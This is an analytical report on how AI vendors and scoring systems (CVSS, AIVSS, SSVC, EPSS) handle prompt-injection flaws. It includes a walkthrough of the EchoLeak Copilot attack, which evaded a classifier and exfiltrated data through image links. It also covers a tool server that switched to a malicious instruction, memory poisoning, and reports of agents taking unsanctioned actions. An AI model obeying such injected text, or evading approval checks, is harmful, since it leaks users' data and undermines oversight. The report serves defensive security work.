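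OpenAI may accept some exploits that fall below the threshold. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes more detailed rules under which the company will "accept partial or probabilistic exploits" if the impact is high and the researcher proves that the result was not a fluke. Someone who had found the 10 per cent email could reasonably submit it, but could not be confident of being paid.

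Microsoft sets no minimum success rate for prompt injection. Its severity table bases the initial rating on what the attacker gains and whether the victim has to act. An injection that steals another user's data, or takes privileged actions on that user's behalf, is Critical if it requires nothing from the victim and Important if it requires an action such as a click. The email would start at Critical. Microsoft's staff also consider how easy an attack is to exploit, and might lower the rating for one that fails nine times in ten, but the company gives no formula for this. The same ratings apply to inputs altered in subtler ways, such as an image changed so that a model misreads it.

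Elsewhere, Microsoft's document gives reliability more weight. An attack that infers something about a model's training data counts only if the attacker can reach a sufficient level of confidence or accuracy. This difference makes sense because a guess about whether someone's medical record was in the training data is worth little if it is often wrong, whereas an attacker who steals a mailbox does the same harm even if the first nine emails failed.

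Google's current programme dates from October 2025, when *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a single set of rules and reward tables for AI flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, an issue counts as AI-related if interaction with a generative model is an integral part of it. Ma and colleagues used a similar test for their dataset, but they also required a software flaw.

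Google pays the most, up to $20,000, for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Gmail. It pays up to $15,000 for attacks that steal sensitive data, as SecurityWeek reported. Bonuses for outstanding reports can raise the total to $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. The email attack that succeeded 10 per cent of the time would count as data theft, but its low success rate might reduce the reward, because under its earlier rules Google judged such reports on probability as well as impact.

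Google doesn't reward jailbreaks. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025), a study of the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, quotes Google's reasons: a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and preventing every jailbreak may be impossible. The first reason applies equally to a user's direct injection against their own assistant. It doesn't apply to an injection in a stranger's email, because the person harmed did not write it.

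Small changes to the attack affect the outcome differently at each company.

| Attack | OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Microsoft's severity table | Google's AI programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email leaks data in 10% of attempts, no click | Below the threshold, possible exception for high impact | Critical, unless ease of exploitation lowers it | Data theft, up to $15,000 |
| The same, but the user must click a link | Below the threshold, same exception | Important | Data theft, up to $15,000 |
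| Email deletes the user's messages in 10% of attempts | Below the threshold, same exception | Critical | Change to a victim's data, up to $20,000 |
| User jailbreaks their own assistant | Out of scope | Content issue, no severity rating | Out of scope |

Later changes have widened the gap between OpenAI's two bounties. The safety programme's top reward at launch was $7,500, reserved for consistently reproducible, high-severity issues, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the older programme for ordinary security flaws became much more generous in November. It now pays up to $30,000 for most critical flaws in core products, and up to $100,000 before bonuses for exceptional ones. OpenAI's staff can move a report from one programme to the other,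 so whether they class it as a safety problem or a security flaw may matter more to the researcher than the size of the harm.

### Why a triage team wants an attack it can repeat

Triage, or deciding which reports are real and how urgent they are, has become harder because people now use AI tools to produce reports in bulk. In October, Google temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through the bounty for its open-source software (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Many of the automated reports were invalid, and some described bugs that did not exist.

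A reliable demonstration lets an engineer quickly tell a real flaw from an imaginary one. If the malicious email works 10 per cent of the time and the engineer tries it five times, there is a 59 per cent chance that every attempt fails, which is also what the engineer would see if the researcher had made the flaw up. For an attack that works half the time, that chance is only 3 per cent.

Repeatable attacks also help engineers fix the bug. OpenAI told researchers that a reliable proof of concept isolates the bug, shows when an attacker can exploit it and demonstrates the damage, according to Pogorelec. After a change, engineers need to check whether the attack still works. If an attack that used to succeed half the time fails five times in a row, that is fairly strong evidence that it no longer works as well. For the email that succeeds 10 per cent of the time, engineers would need about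 33 failures in a row to be as confident. If extra training only cuts the rate from 10 per cent to 5, they would need to run the attack several hundred times on each version to be reasonably sure the training helped.

Reproducing vulnerabilities and testing fixes takes real effort, but that effort is shrinking, and OpenAI's engineers already use the company's models for both. Once a program can set up a fresh mailbox and replay an email automatically, 33 runs take little effort. Deciding what to change is harder, and more runs won't resolve that if the cause is the model's general willingness to follow instructions.

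### What a 50 per cent threshold leaves out

An attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, seven attempts give a 52 per cent chance of at least one success. Seven copies sent to one person are unlikely to be independent, but an attacker with a list of addresses doesn't need any particular recipient's assistant to obey. The same email sent to 10,000 people with similar assistants would leak about 1,000 mailboxes.

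The threshold is also a poor way to exclude flukes, which seems to be its purpose. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many times the attack must be run. If an attack works five times in ten, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 81 per cent, and an attack with a true rate of 40 per cent would pass such a test more than a third of the time. Ten successes in a hundred runs would fail the threshold, but they are much better evidence that the attack is real and repeatable, because they put the true rate between roughly 5 and 18 per cent. Asking researchers to report how many times they ran the attack and how often it worked would exclude flukes without excluding unreliable attacks that do a lot of damage.

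*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues that the threshold is far too high because some flaws can do substantial damage even if they are reproducible in only one scenario. When the essay was written, the programme had rewarded only six findings, and the average payout over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The essay suggests that robust products are the most likely explanation, ahead of low awareness or stingy judging. Six rewards are too few to show whether good reports were being rejected because of the threshold.

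The 50 per cent threshold may exclude fewer attacks than it appears to. When Gray Swan reran successful attacks from its contest, those on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. Rehberger's main attack on Claude Code worked in three of five runs. A researcher can often get an injection past 50 per cent by refining it, and a skilled attacker would do the same.

But refining the attack takes time, and the vendor does not know about the problem in the meantime. A vendor that accepted the 10 per cent version could have its own staff find out how much worse the attack can get.

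### EchoLeak: losing data without a click

In June 2025, Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, published EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's mail and files to answer questions. The attacker only had to send an email. When the user later asked about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with the user's own documents and put them all in the same prompt. Instructions in the email then caused the model to put sensitive information from those documents into a web address in its answer.

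Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected instructions, but it missed an email that addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI system.

The rest of the attack relied on ordinary software. Copilot was supposed to remove links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter did not recognise one less common way of writing them. The same gap let through an image. Browsers fetch images automatically, so displaying the answer sent out the image's address, which contained the user's data. Microsoft's restrictions on which sites the page could load images from should have stopped the request, but the permitted sites included Microsoft services that would fetch an outside address for the browser.

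EchoLeak was therefore a mixed attack. It would have failed if either the model had ignored the email or the filter had removed every outside link and image. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said it knew of no affected customers. It did not explain in its short public notice which part it had changed. A correct filter would have closed this route however the next email was worded, while a better classifier would only have made such emails harder to write.

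Microsoft gave the flaw a CVSS score of 9.3 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). Both treated the attack as simple and as needing no action from the victim. The scores differ because Microsoft also judged that the harm spread beyond the vulnerable component and that the attacker could alter some data, whereas the database recorded only a loss of confidentiality. Neither score includes the likelihood that the model follows the instructions in the email.

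The victim had to ask Copilot a question. In both scores, that counts as normal use of the product rather than a step in the attack. By the same reasoning, asking a mail assistant for a summary wouldn't count as user interaction, which supports a starting rating of Critical for the invented email.

If EchoLeak had affected an OpenAI product, the rules that applied might have depended on how a researcher described it. The attack would have to work at least half the time if reported as a hijacked agent, but if reported as a faulty link filter it would look like an ordinary security flaw, for which OpenAI pays far more. OpenAI (2025) also assigns CVEs to technical flaws that outsiders find in its products if the flaws could reasonably compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability. A researcher who can point to broken code therefore has more options than one who has only an email that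 persuades the agent, even when the victim loses the same data.

### DeepSeek's warning

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released an open-source agent harness on 13 August 2026. According to Hyrax's *DeepSeek Harness Admits Prompt Injection by Design* (2026), the harness's Safe Use Policy warns that the agent may act on instructions in the material it reads, even when they conflict with the user's request.

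Hyrax, which sells automated code review, says DeepSeek's warning describes prompt injection as "an intended operating mode". That goes too far, because a vendor can warn of a risk without intending it, and other vendors admit much the same weakness. OpenAI, for example, has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved. DeepSeek at least tells users plainly that while the agent reads strangers' text, it shouldn't have access to anything they aren't prepared to lose.

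The warning may also change who is responsible. Under a policy like this, a vendor could answer a report of the 10 per cent email by saying that the agent behaved as documented, much as Anthropic told Wiz that GhostApproval was outside its threat model. Seven of the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied gave expected model behaviour as a reason for excluding some AI flaws. Hyrax contrasts DeepSeek's policy with Pillar Security's August finding that instructions in a proposed code change could redirect a triage agent built with Google's ADK. People treated that as a flaw to disclose, although the agent behaved similarly.

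DeepSeek has a better excuse than most companies because users can replace every part of its harness, including the permission policy and the loop that runs the agent, so DeepSeek can't know what a hijacked agent will be able to reach. Google, by contrast, ran its own triage workflows and chose what access they had.

Vendors should still be held responsible for the software around a model, even if they have warned users about the model itself. If a user forbids the agent to send anything to outside addresses and a bug lets a message through, the harness has failed to enforce that rule, whether or not an injected instruction prompted the attempt. OpenClaw's maintainers make this distinction in their security policy, which excludes prompt injections unless they get past a permission, login or sandbox check.

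### Do AI flaws need rules of their own?

Piao and colleagues describe two views on whether AI flaws need their own vulnerability rules. In the first, existing policies already cover these flaws because only the broken security property matters. If an attacker can read private data, the vendor has a vulnerability, whether the attacker used SQL injection or prompt injection. In the second, AI flaws are different enough to need separate rules, because they come from behaviour that a model learned and often have no line of code to correct.

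The policies in the study give the first view some support. Vendors accepted 91 per cent of the AI flaws that they described by the security goal violated, such as unauthorised access to data. They accepted prompt injection in 10 of 14 mentions and jailbreaking in only 3 of 11. These counts are small, and they describe what vendors wrote, not how they handled reports. Cursor's policy did not mention AI flaws, but the company had fixed at least one that let a prompt injection run code.

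Piao and colleagues also suggest that most vendors hold the first view, because 82 per cent had no rules specific to AI. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because about 36 per cent of all the vendors had no channel for reporting any kind of flaw, which suggests that many had not considered the question.

Vendors that publish separate rules have often done so because the problems are hard to fix. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered some AI issues before the new programme, distinguish a security loophole, which needs a fix, from an abuse risk, which is "often inherent to product features". Google usually handles an abuse risk by adding protections and keeping the feature. For example, a mail assistant has to read strangers' emails, so a vendor can only limit what the assistant does after reading them.

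The study quotes OpenAI as once arguing that model security issues don't suit bug bounties because they are not "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". At the time, OpenAI accepted reports about its models through a separate channel and paid nothing for them. Under its 2026 programme, it now pays for some injections that have no software flaw behind them. Five vendors in the study had already excluded flaws that researchers could not reproduce, so the 50 per cent rule adds a numerical threshold to an existing practice.

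The first view is better for deciding how serious a flaw is. A user whose mail reaches a stranger is harmed just as much when the cause is a model's mistake, and Microsoft's table reflects this. The second view is better for deciding what evidence to ask for and who should respond. An engineer can correct a link filter after seeing it fail once, but measuring a model's behaviour takes many runs, and the fix often has to include removing some of the agent's access because retraining isn't enough.

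OpenAI uses its threshold, which is a rule about evidence, to decide which harms deserve a reward. For a malicious email that works 10 per cent of the time, a vendor could instead rate the severity by the data exposed, ask for a hundred runs as proof, and send the report to the team that controls what the assistant is allowed to do after reading a stranger's message.

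## CVSS, AIVSS and SSVC applied to the same two flaws

An organisation that runs an agent has to decide which known flaws to deal with first, and many go by a published score. CVSS is the usual score, AIVSS adapts it to agents, and SSVC replaces the score with a decision about when to act. The three methods don't always agree when applied to the same two flaws.

Suppose a clinic uses the mail assistant to handle referrals from other doctors, and the assistant has two flaws. One is the missing login check on its script service, which doesn't involve the model. The other is an injection weakness that sometimes lets a stranger's email make the model forward or delete a few messages.

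### What CVSS 4.0 records about an attack

A CVSS base score combines ratings for how an attacker exploits a flaw with ratings for the damage. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) specifies version 4.0, and four of its inputs matter most here.

Attack complexity is High if the attacker has to get around a protection built into the system, and Low otherwise. According to the specification, it "does not relate to the amount of time or attempts" an attacker needs.

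Attack requirements are Present if success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't fully control. The standard example is a race condition, where the attacker has to act at exactly the right moment and may need several tries. This metric comes closest to recording reliability, but an attack that works nine times in ten gets the same rating as one that works once in a thousand.

User interaction can be None, Passive or Active. It covers only human users, so persuading a model doesn't count. If a receptionist has to ask for a summary before the assistant reads the malicious email, an assessor would probably choose Passive. If the assistant reads every message as it arrives, the rating is None.

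CVSS 4.0 also rates damage twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any other systems affected. The second set of ratings is important for agents because their tools act on other systems, but both sets depend on where the assessor draws the boundary of the vulnerable system. The AWS flaw from CoreBreak, for instance, is rated "none" for harm to other systems.

None of these inputs measures how often an attack succeeds. An assessor scoring the injection weakness could treat the model's resistance as a protection to get around, which makes complexity High, or as a condition outside the attacker's control, which makes requirements Present. The second seems the better fit, because the same email can succeed once and fail the next time. Either way, training that cut the success rate from 50 per cent to 1 per cent would leave the score unchanged.

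The missing login check scores 9.3 if it gives an attacker on the internet full control of the clinic's machine and does no harm elsewhere. The injection weakness's score of 5.0 is invented, and suits an attack that does limited damage. An injection that exposed the whole mailbox would score much higher, as EchoLeak did. The gap of 4.3 is therefore a poor measure of how often either attack works.

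Both figures are base scores, which assume a reasonable worst case. The clinic can adjust them for its own network and for evidence of attacks, but public databases usually publish only the base score. *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*, from the bug-bounty platform Intigriti, argues that CVSS still suits many AI security findings, but that AI safety findings need customer-specific ratings. An injection that deletes a referral could reasonably belong in either group.

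### How AIVSS adds the agent's abilities to the score

OWASP designed AIVSS, the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System, to raise a CVSS score according to what the agent can do. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March. It was still the current version in mid-2026, according to the security company Spektion. The calculation has two steps:

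uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

score = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum is the total for ten characteristics of the agent, each of which scores 0, 0.5 or 1.

| Factor | Scores 0 if | Scores 1 if | Clinic's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | It acts alone in live or critical systems | 1 |
| Tools | It has read-only tools or none | It has broad, powerful tools | 1 |
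| Language | It takes only structured input | Ordinary language drives its tools and plans | 1 |
| Context | It ignores its surroundings | Broad signals from its surroundings drive decisions | 1 |
| Non-determinism | It follows fixed rules or a fixed random seed | Its behaviour varies a lot and guardrails are weak | 1 |
| Opacity | Its decisions are fully traceable | Nobody can trace why it acted | 1 |
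| Persistence | It has no memory | It remembers across sessions | 1 |
| Identity | It uses one fixed account | It takes on different roles as it runs | 0.5 |
| Multi-agent | It works alone | It coordinates with many other agents | 0.5 |
| Self-modification | Its configuration is fixed | It can change its tools or write and run code | 1 |

The clinic's assistant has a factor sum of 9. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for absent or weak protections, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong, tested ones. OWASP recommends a threat multiplier of 0.97 and a mitigation factor of 1.00 unless the assessor has evidence for other values.

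### Why both flaws come out as Critical

For the missing login check, the uplift is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.97, or about 0.6, which raises the score from 9.3 to 9.9. For the injection weakness, the uplift is 5 × 0.9 × 0.97, or about 4.4, which raises the score from 5.0 to 9.4. The gap between the two scores shrinks from 4.3 to 0.5. Both flaws are now in the Critical band, which starts at 9.0, and OWASP advises treating scores in the same band as equivalent.

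The formula compresses scores like this because it is a weighted average of 10 and the CVSS score. If *k* is the factor sum divided by 10 and multiplied by the threat multiplier, the score before mitigation is *k* × 10 + (1 − *k*) × CVSS. For the clinic's assistant, *k* is 0.873, so the CVSS score has a weight of only 12.7 per cent. Any flaw in this assistant with a CVSS score of 1.8 or more is rated Critical. A harmless bug with a CVSS score of 0 would score 8.7, near the top of the High band.

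If every flaw in the assistant has the same factors and multipliers, AIVSS ranks them in the same order as CVSS but puts most of them in one severity band. AIVSS may therefore be more useful for deciding which agents need attention than for ranking the flaws in one agent.

OWASP's worked examples are less consistent about whether the factors describe the agent or the flaw. In its example of a malicious software library, language and context both score 0 because they play no part in the attack. Scored this way, the clinic's login flaw might have a factor sum of 6, without language, context or non-determinism, and its score would fall only slightly, to 9.7. But a similar model-independent flaw with a CVSS score of 7.0 would get 8.7, below the injection weakness at 9.4. OWASP accepts such reversals and recommends setting priorities by AIVSS order instead of CVSS order.

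Changing one input at a time shows what affects the two scores.

| Change | Missing login check | Injection weakness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| Attackers are exploiting it | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| The attack is only theoretical | 9.6 | 7.3 |
| Non-determinism falls from 1 to 0 | 9.8 | 8.9 |
| Tools fall from 1 to 0 | 9.8 | 8.9 |
| Partial mitigation | 8.2 | 7.8 |
| Strong mitigation | 6.6 | 6.3 |

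Evidence of real attacks barely changes either score. OWASP says it set 0.97 so close to 1.00 because a prompt injection is ordinary text that takes little technical work to reuse, and because AI tools can quickly turn a published description into a working exploit. The second reason is plausible after the 2026 Langflow flaw, which attackers tried to exploit within a day. But attackers leave some published exploits unused for months, as they seem to have done with Flowise, and a clinic with limited staff would want to know which ones are being used.

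### Why less predictable behaviour raises the score

Lowering only the non-determinism factor moves the injection weakness from Critical to High. Unpredictable behaviour therefore raises the severity rating, even though it may be why the attack often fails.

OWASP explains that an agent's flaws may appear only under certain random conditions, so an assessor should consider how probable an attack is as well as whether it is possible. That is sensible, but the formula has no input for probability. An injection that works 1 per cent of the time gets the same non-determinism score as one that works 90 per cent of the time if the agent is equally variable in both cases.

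A better argument for the factor is that unpredictable agents are harder to test, since an attack that fails in a few trials may still work later. An agent with weak guardrails may also do something harmful that nobody thought to test. Both are reasons to be less confident in a low risk estimate, but they don't show that each attack is more likely to work.

Fixing a model's random seed, the number that determines its random choices, lowers the AIVSS score but can make an attack perfectly reliable. The same input should then produce the same output, so if one email works against the assistant, the identical email will work every time in the same conversation.

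Unpredictability can also both lower and raise a score. In OWASP's example of an attacker who slowly changes an assistant's goals, the CVSS score is only 2.1, partly because the attack takes skill and "trial-and-error". The AIVSS formula then raises the score to 7.1, partly because the model's responses vary. Lowering the CVSS score for trial and error is hard to reconcile with FIRST's rule that complexity doesn't depend on the number of attempts, although the attacker in the example does have to avoid safety filters.

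### When does limiting the agent help more than a patch?

OWASP calls an agent's abilities a "force multiplier". It compares a database flaw in a passive reporting tool with the same flaw in an agent that can read the data, understand it and email it to a competitor. The agent can do more damage, but CVSS 4.0 already includes ratings for harm to other systems, and OWASP tells assessors to base them on everything the agent can reach through its tools. The tools factor then counts much of the same access again.

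The formula also gives all ten factors equal weight. The injection weakness's score would fall to 8.9 whether the clinic took away the assistant's tools or made the model's behaviour predictable. Only the first change would stop the assistant from forwarding or deleting anything, because it removes the send and delete tools.

OWASP recommends limiting an agent's abilities when they are the main source of risk, warning that "Patching without constraining the agent's amplification factors will not materially reduce AIVSS risk". This is good advice for the injection weakness, because the clinic has no faulty code to correct and could prevent the damage by giving the assistant read-only access to mail.

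The advice would be wrong for the missing login check, because a correct patch removes the flaw and leaves nothing to score. OWASP seems to recognise this, since it gives the advice for flaws like its poisoned-memory example. The agent adds 3.1 points to that flaw's CVSS score of 5.8, but only 0.6 to the login flaw's score.

Following the advice would still not lower the clinic's AIVSS score much. With read-only tools, no scripts and a person approving every action, the factor sum would fall from 9 to 6 and the injection weakness would score 7.9. The assessor should also lower the CVSS score, since the attacker could do much less. But even with a CVSS score of 1.0, the AIVSS score would be 6.2, in the Medium band.

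The mitigation factor is similarly limited and can reduce a score by at most a third. OWASP argues that no protection fully removes the risk from unpredictable agents, but calls the limit provisional and wants to adjust it as organisations report results. That limit is too low for the login flaw, because a firewall that blocks every outside connection could reduce a stranger's chance of success to almost nothing.

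### Running the flaws through SSVC

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) does not produce a score. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* describes it as a method that organisations should adapt to their own role, because a supplier writing a patch faces different decisions from a deployer, the organisation installing it. The clinic is a deployer.

CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* provides an example tree for deployers with four inputs:

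- Exploitation is None, Public PoC (a public proof of concept or a well-known method) or Active.
- Exposure is Small for a local program or tightly controlled network, Controlled for a service with some restrictions, and Open for one on the internet.
- Automatable is Yes if an attacker can "reliably automate" everything from finding targets to exploiting them.
- Human impact combines harm to safety with harm to the organisation's work, and runs from Low to Very High.

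The outcome is Defer, Scheduled (at the next regular maintenance), Out-of-cycle (at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary) or Immediate (stopping normal work if necessary).

Suppose either flaw could let an attacker delete an urgent referral, and a patient could die as a result. Human impact is then High for both, even if the clinic can keep working. Both have well-known methods of exploitation. Exposure is Open for the injection because anyone can email the clinic, and for the script service if it is on the internet. An attacker can automate requests to the script service, but it is still unclear whether the injection can be automated too.

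| Situation | Missing login check | Injection weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No known attacks, injection not automatable | Out-of-cycle | Scheduled |
| No known attacks, injection automatable | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle |
| Attackers are using both, injection not automatable | Immediate | Out-of-cycle |
| A firewall restricts the service, no known attacks, injection not automatable | Scheduled | Scheduled |
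| A firewall restricts the service, attackers are using only the injection, injection not automatable | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |

SecPod's *Understanding stake holder specific vulnerability categorization SSVC for risk prioritization* lists four possible reasons for answering No. Attackers may not be able to find targets on the network, each target may need human attention, common security settings may block delivery, or default protections may stop the exploit.

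Email addresses are easy to find and email is easy to deliver, so the first and third reasons don't apply. The other two might, because each clinic's assistant could need a differently worded attack and the model's training stops many attempts. But a program could send the same email to thousands of similar assistants and succeed many times without human help. That could reasonably meet CERT/CC's definition, even though each email usually fails.

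For systems on the internet, switching Automatable from No to Yes changes the outcome in only 5 of the 12 combinations of exploitation and impact. For example, if the clinic rated the injection's impact as Medium and there were no known attacks, the outcome would be Scheduled either way.

Protections count for more in SSVC than in AIVSS. A firewall can change exposure from Open to Controlled, and the clinic can then go through the decision tree again. CERT/CC warns that the Controlled value is valid only until somebody changes the firewall rule. If no patch exists, as with the injection weakness, the clinic still has to choose between reducing the risk another way and accepting it.

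The outcome also depends on which SSVC tree the assessor uses. *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes a tree with different outcomes: Track, Track*, Attend and Act. Its five inputs are exploitation, technical impact, automatability, how much essential work depends on the system, and effects on public well-being. They don't include exposure, so putting the script service behind a firewall would leave the login flaw's outcome unchanged unless the assessor decided that the firewall also made the attack harder to automate.

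OWASP is working on an SSVC decision tree for agent vulnerabilities, to be used alongside AIVSS. The tree could assign different deadlines to the many flaws that AIVSS rates Critical, but only if it includes information that AIVSS leaves out, such as exposure.

### What EPSS and the list of exploited flaws add

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, or EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a published vulnerability in the next 30 days. Each score comes with a percentile, so a flaw at the 95th percentile scores higher than 95 per cent of the others (GitHub, 2024).

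This estimate is the probability that anyone will exploit the flaw, whereas reliability is how often an attempt works. It covers attacks anywhere, so the clinic can't use it to determine whether its own script service is reachable.

A forecast can shorten the list of urgent fixes. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, fixing everything with a CVSS score of 7.0 or higher can cover more than half of all published vulnerabilities, although attackers exploit only a small fraction of them. The company, which builds EPSS and sells support for it, released version 5 on 15 June 2026. Version 5 scored 0.633 on a measure of how well the model ranks exploited flaws above the rest, up from 0.514 for version 4. On this measure, a random guess scores about 0.025 and a perfect model scores 1.

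Cisco Talos' *Less panic patching more precision* similarly argues for using EPSS alongside CVSS, because attackers may be exploiting a flaw that scores 7.2 on CVSS while nobody exploits one that scores 9.8.

EPSS covers only vulnerabilities with CVE numbers. If the assistant's vendor published the missing login check as a CVE, the clinic could look up its EPSS estimate. The injection weakness would probably have no CVE number and therefore no estimate, and somebody could easily mistake the missing estimate for a low one. Tools that read the official CVE list would also miss some flaws that have CVE numbers. On 5 October, Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 CVE numbers that were in public use but had no official record.

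CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities records attacks that have already happened. CISA (2022) says the first entries, from November 2021, came from its own use of SSVC. If the missing login check appeared on the list, the clinic could set exploitation to Active in the deployer tree, and the outcome would change from Out-of-cycle to Immediate.

A listing is therefore a good reason to fix a flaw quickly, but waiting for one can leave systems exposed, since the 2026 Langflow flaw was added only after attacks had begun. The list also requires a CVE number, so an injection weakness without one can't appear even if attackers use it. SSVC is more flexible here because credible public reports of attacks are enough for an Active rating.

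### Which flaw should the clinic deal with first?

If the script service is on the internet and nobody is known to be exploiting the injection, fixing the login check first is consistent with every method. CVSS ranks it well above the injection. AIVSS puts both flaws in the same band, and the deployer tree gives the login check either an earlier deadline or the same one. EPSS or the list of exploited flaws might add urgency, but neither would give the clinic a reason to wait.

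The methods give conflicting priorities when a firewall restricts the service and attackers are already using the injection. The CVSS base scores are still 9.3 and 5.0, and AIVSS rates both flaws Critical, at 9.9 and 9.5. Under the deployer tree, the login check flaw can wait until the next maintenance, but the injection needs action at the next opportunity. The tree gives the better answer here because it accounts for who can reach each flaw and what attackers are doing. Adjusting CVSS for the clinic's network would narrow the disagreement, but many people who read a published score never adjust it.

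None of the three methods factors in how long a repair takes. The clinic might be able to install the login patch in ten minutes, while limiting what the assistant can do with strangers' email could take weeks and slow referrals. Installing the patch first would then be reasonable, even if the tree gives it the later deadline, because ten minutes would hardly delay the other work.

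## The Frontier Model Forum's 2026 guidance: who should fix what

The clinic could install a login patch in ten minutes, but somebody else would have to write it, and only the model's developer could train the model to resist instructions in strangers' emails. The Frontier Model Forum's brief of 3 June 2026 divides this work among those involved. It assigns the least work to the companies that write harnesses, even though mistakes in harness code made CoreBreak, Plugin4Shell and GhostApproval possible.

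### Duties for everyone except the harness provider

The Forum says model developers should anticipate how others will deploy their models, assess the general risks and help with downstream safeguards. It adds that they still have work to do on prompt injection, memory poisoning and safe tool use.

Deployers, who offer the agent to users, are given the most specific responsibilities. They should run the agent in a sandbox, give it only the access it needs, watch for unusual behaviour and validate its inputs and outputs. Where appropriate, they should also keep audit logs. Users decide what the agent may access. The shops and websites that agents visit may also have a role, because they may be able to detect how much authority an agent has.

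The brief defines providers of tools and harnesses but assigns them no duties. The Forum may have thought duties unnecessary because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI write both models and harnesses, though many harness makers, such as Flowise and OpenClaw, don't train models. The brief does recommend using the harness as a control point for monitoring and enforcement, since the agent's actions pass through it. Its measures don't include patching, although it refers readers to NIST's general framework for secure software development.

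The omission may come from how the Forum thinks harnesses fail. It groups the harness with the model as a source of "probabilistic, hard-to-predict failure modes", and treats the sandbox and tool access as the place for conventional controls. That fits a harness that stores a stranger's instructions in memory, but a harness that doesn't check who is calling fails the same way every time and needs an ordinary software fix.

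### How established are the established measures?

The Forum calls the deployers' measures established, and security teams used them long before agents existed. It says research on resisting prompt injection is still maturing and advises against relying on detection alone.

Memory poisoning is a slower form of the same problem. A stranger's email might cause the mail assistant to save a note that a supplier has changed its bank details. Weeks later, the assistant reads the note and puts the wrong account number in a payment request. Deleting the email would not help, because the false note would still be in the assistant's memory.

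Some of the established measures still have unresolved problems when applied to agents. The Forum's list of open questions includes how to grant access for one task and revoke it afterwards, and how to monitor long workflows without invading users' privacy. Access control is an old technique, but an agent may need different access for each task, and daily tasks become tedious if the user has to grant permission every time.

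### What government agencies ask for

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It assigns practices to developers, vendors and operators, and covers more of the harness than the Forum's guidance does. The agencies want permissions checked on every request, because an agent that checks only at start-up may act on an approval that is no longer valid. They also want agents to stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain. Gemini CLI instead allowed every command when it found no allowlist.

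The agencies are also more cautious than the Forum, which leaves deployers to weigh security against usefulness. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and a coding agent that can change a company's main product would be hard to fit within that limit.

The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guide to the protocol that links agents to outside tools, gives the clearest advice on patching. It recommends that organisations keep an inventory of their tool servers with versions and patch history, track new vulnerabilities, and scan their networks for servers that require no login. The Forum cites the guide's warning that the protocol's security depends on careful implementation, but doesn't repeat its advice on patching.

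Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued interim advice in August, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions. It warned organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model or framework, according to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026). The centre's earlier guidance told teams to decide before deployment who owns an agent, who approves its access and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Naming an owner matters because each server needs someone responsible for installing patches. Flowise's patch was available for half a year before the first known attacks.

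More detailed American guidance may follow. NIST has proposed sets of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents working together.

### Measures that can prevent an attack

A patch or a correct check in the harness stops model-independent and mixed attacks that use the flaw, but it doesn't stop an email from persuading the agent to misuse a permitted tool.

Validation means checking a tool's inputs before the tool runs, for example by rejecting a file path where the tool expects a number. The check has to cover every input. In an NSA example, a request to a calculator tool contains a harmless-looking sum and another setting that makes the tool read or write a file. Validation also doesn't stop a well-formed request for something the user has no right to see.

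Training, injection filters and markers around outside text make model-dependent and mixed attacks succeed less often. The Australian Signals Directorate says input controls such as filters are a partial remedy.

Some vendors list vetted tools in a directory to make users less likely to connect a malicious one, but a tool can change after it is vetted. In one demonstration described by the NSA, a malicious tool server presented a harmless instruction when the user installed it, then switched to a malicious one after its second use. The new instruction manipulated the agent into exposing the user's WhatsApp messages. Requiring fresh approval whenever a tool's description changes would have given the user a chance to notice the switch.

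Human approval can stop a harmful action if the approval prompt is accurate and the person reads it. The Frontier Model Forum worries that when people click through these prompts, the result is an illusion of oversight. The Australian Signals Directorate says the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that makes this decision could be persuaded not to ask.

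### Measures that limit the damage

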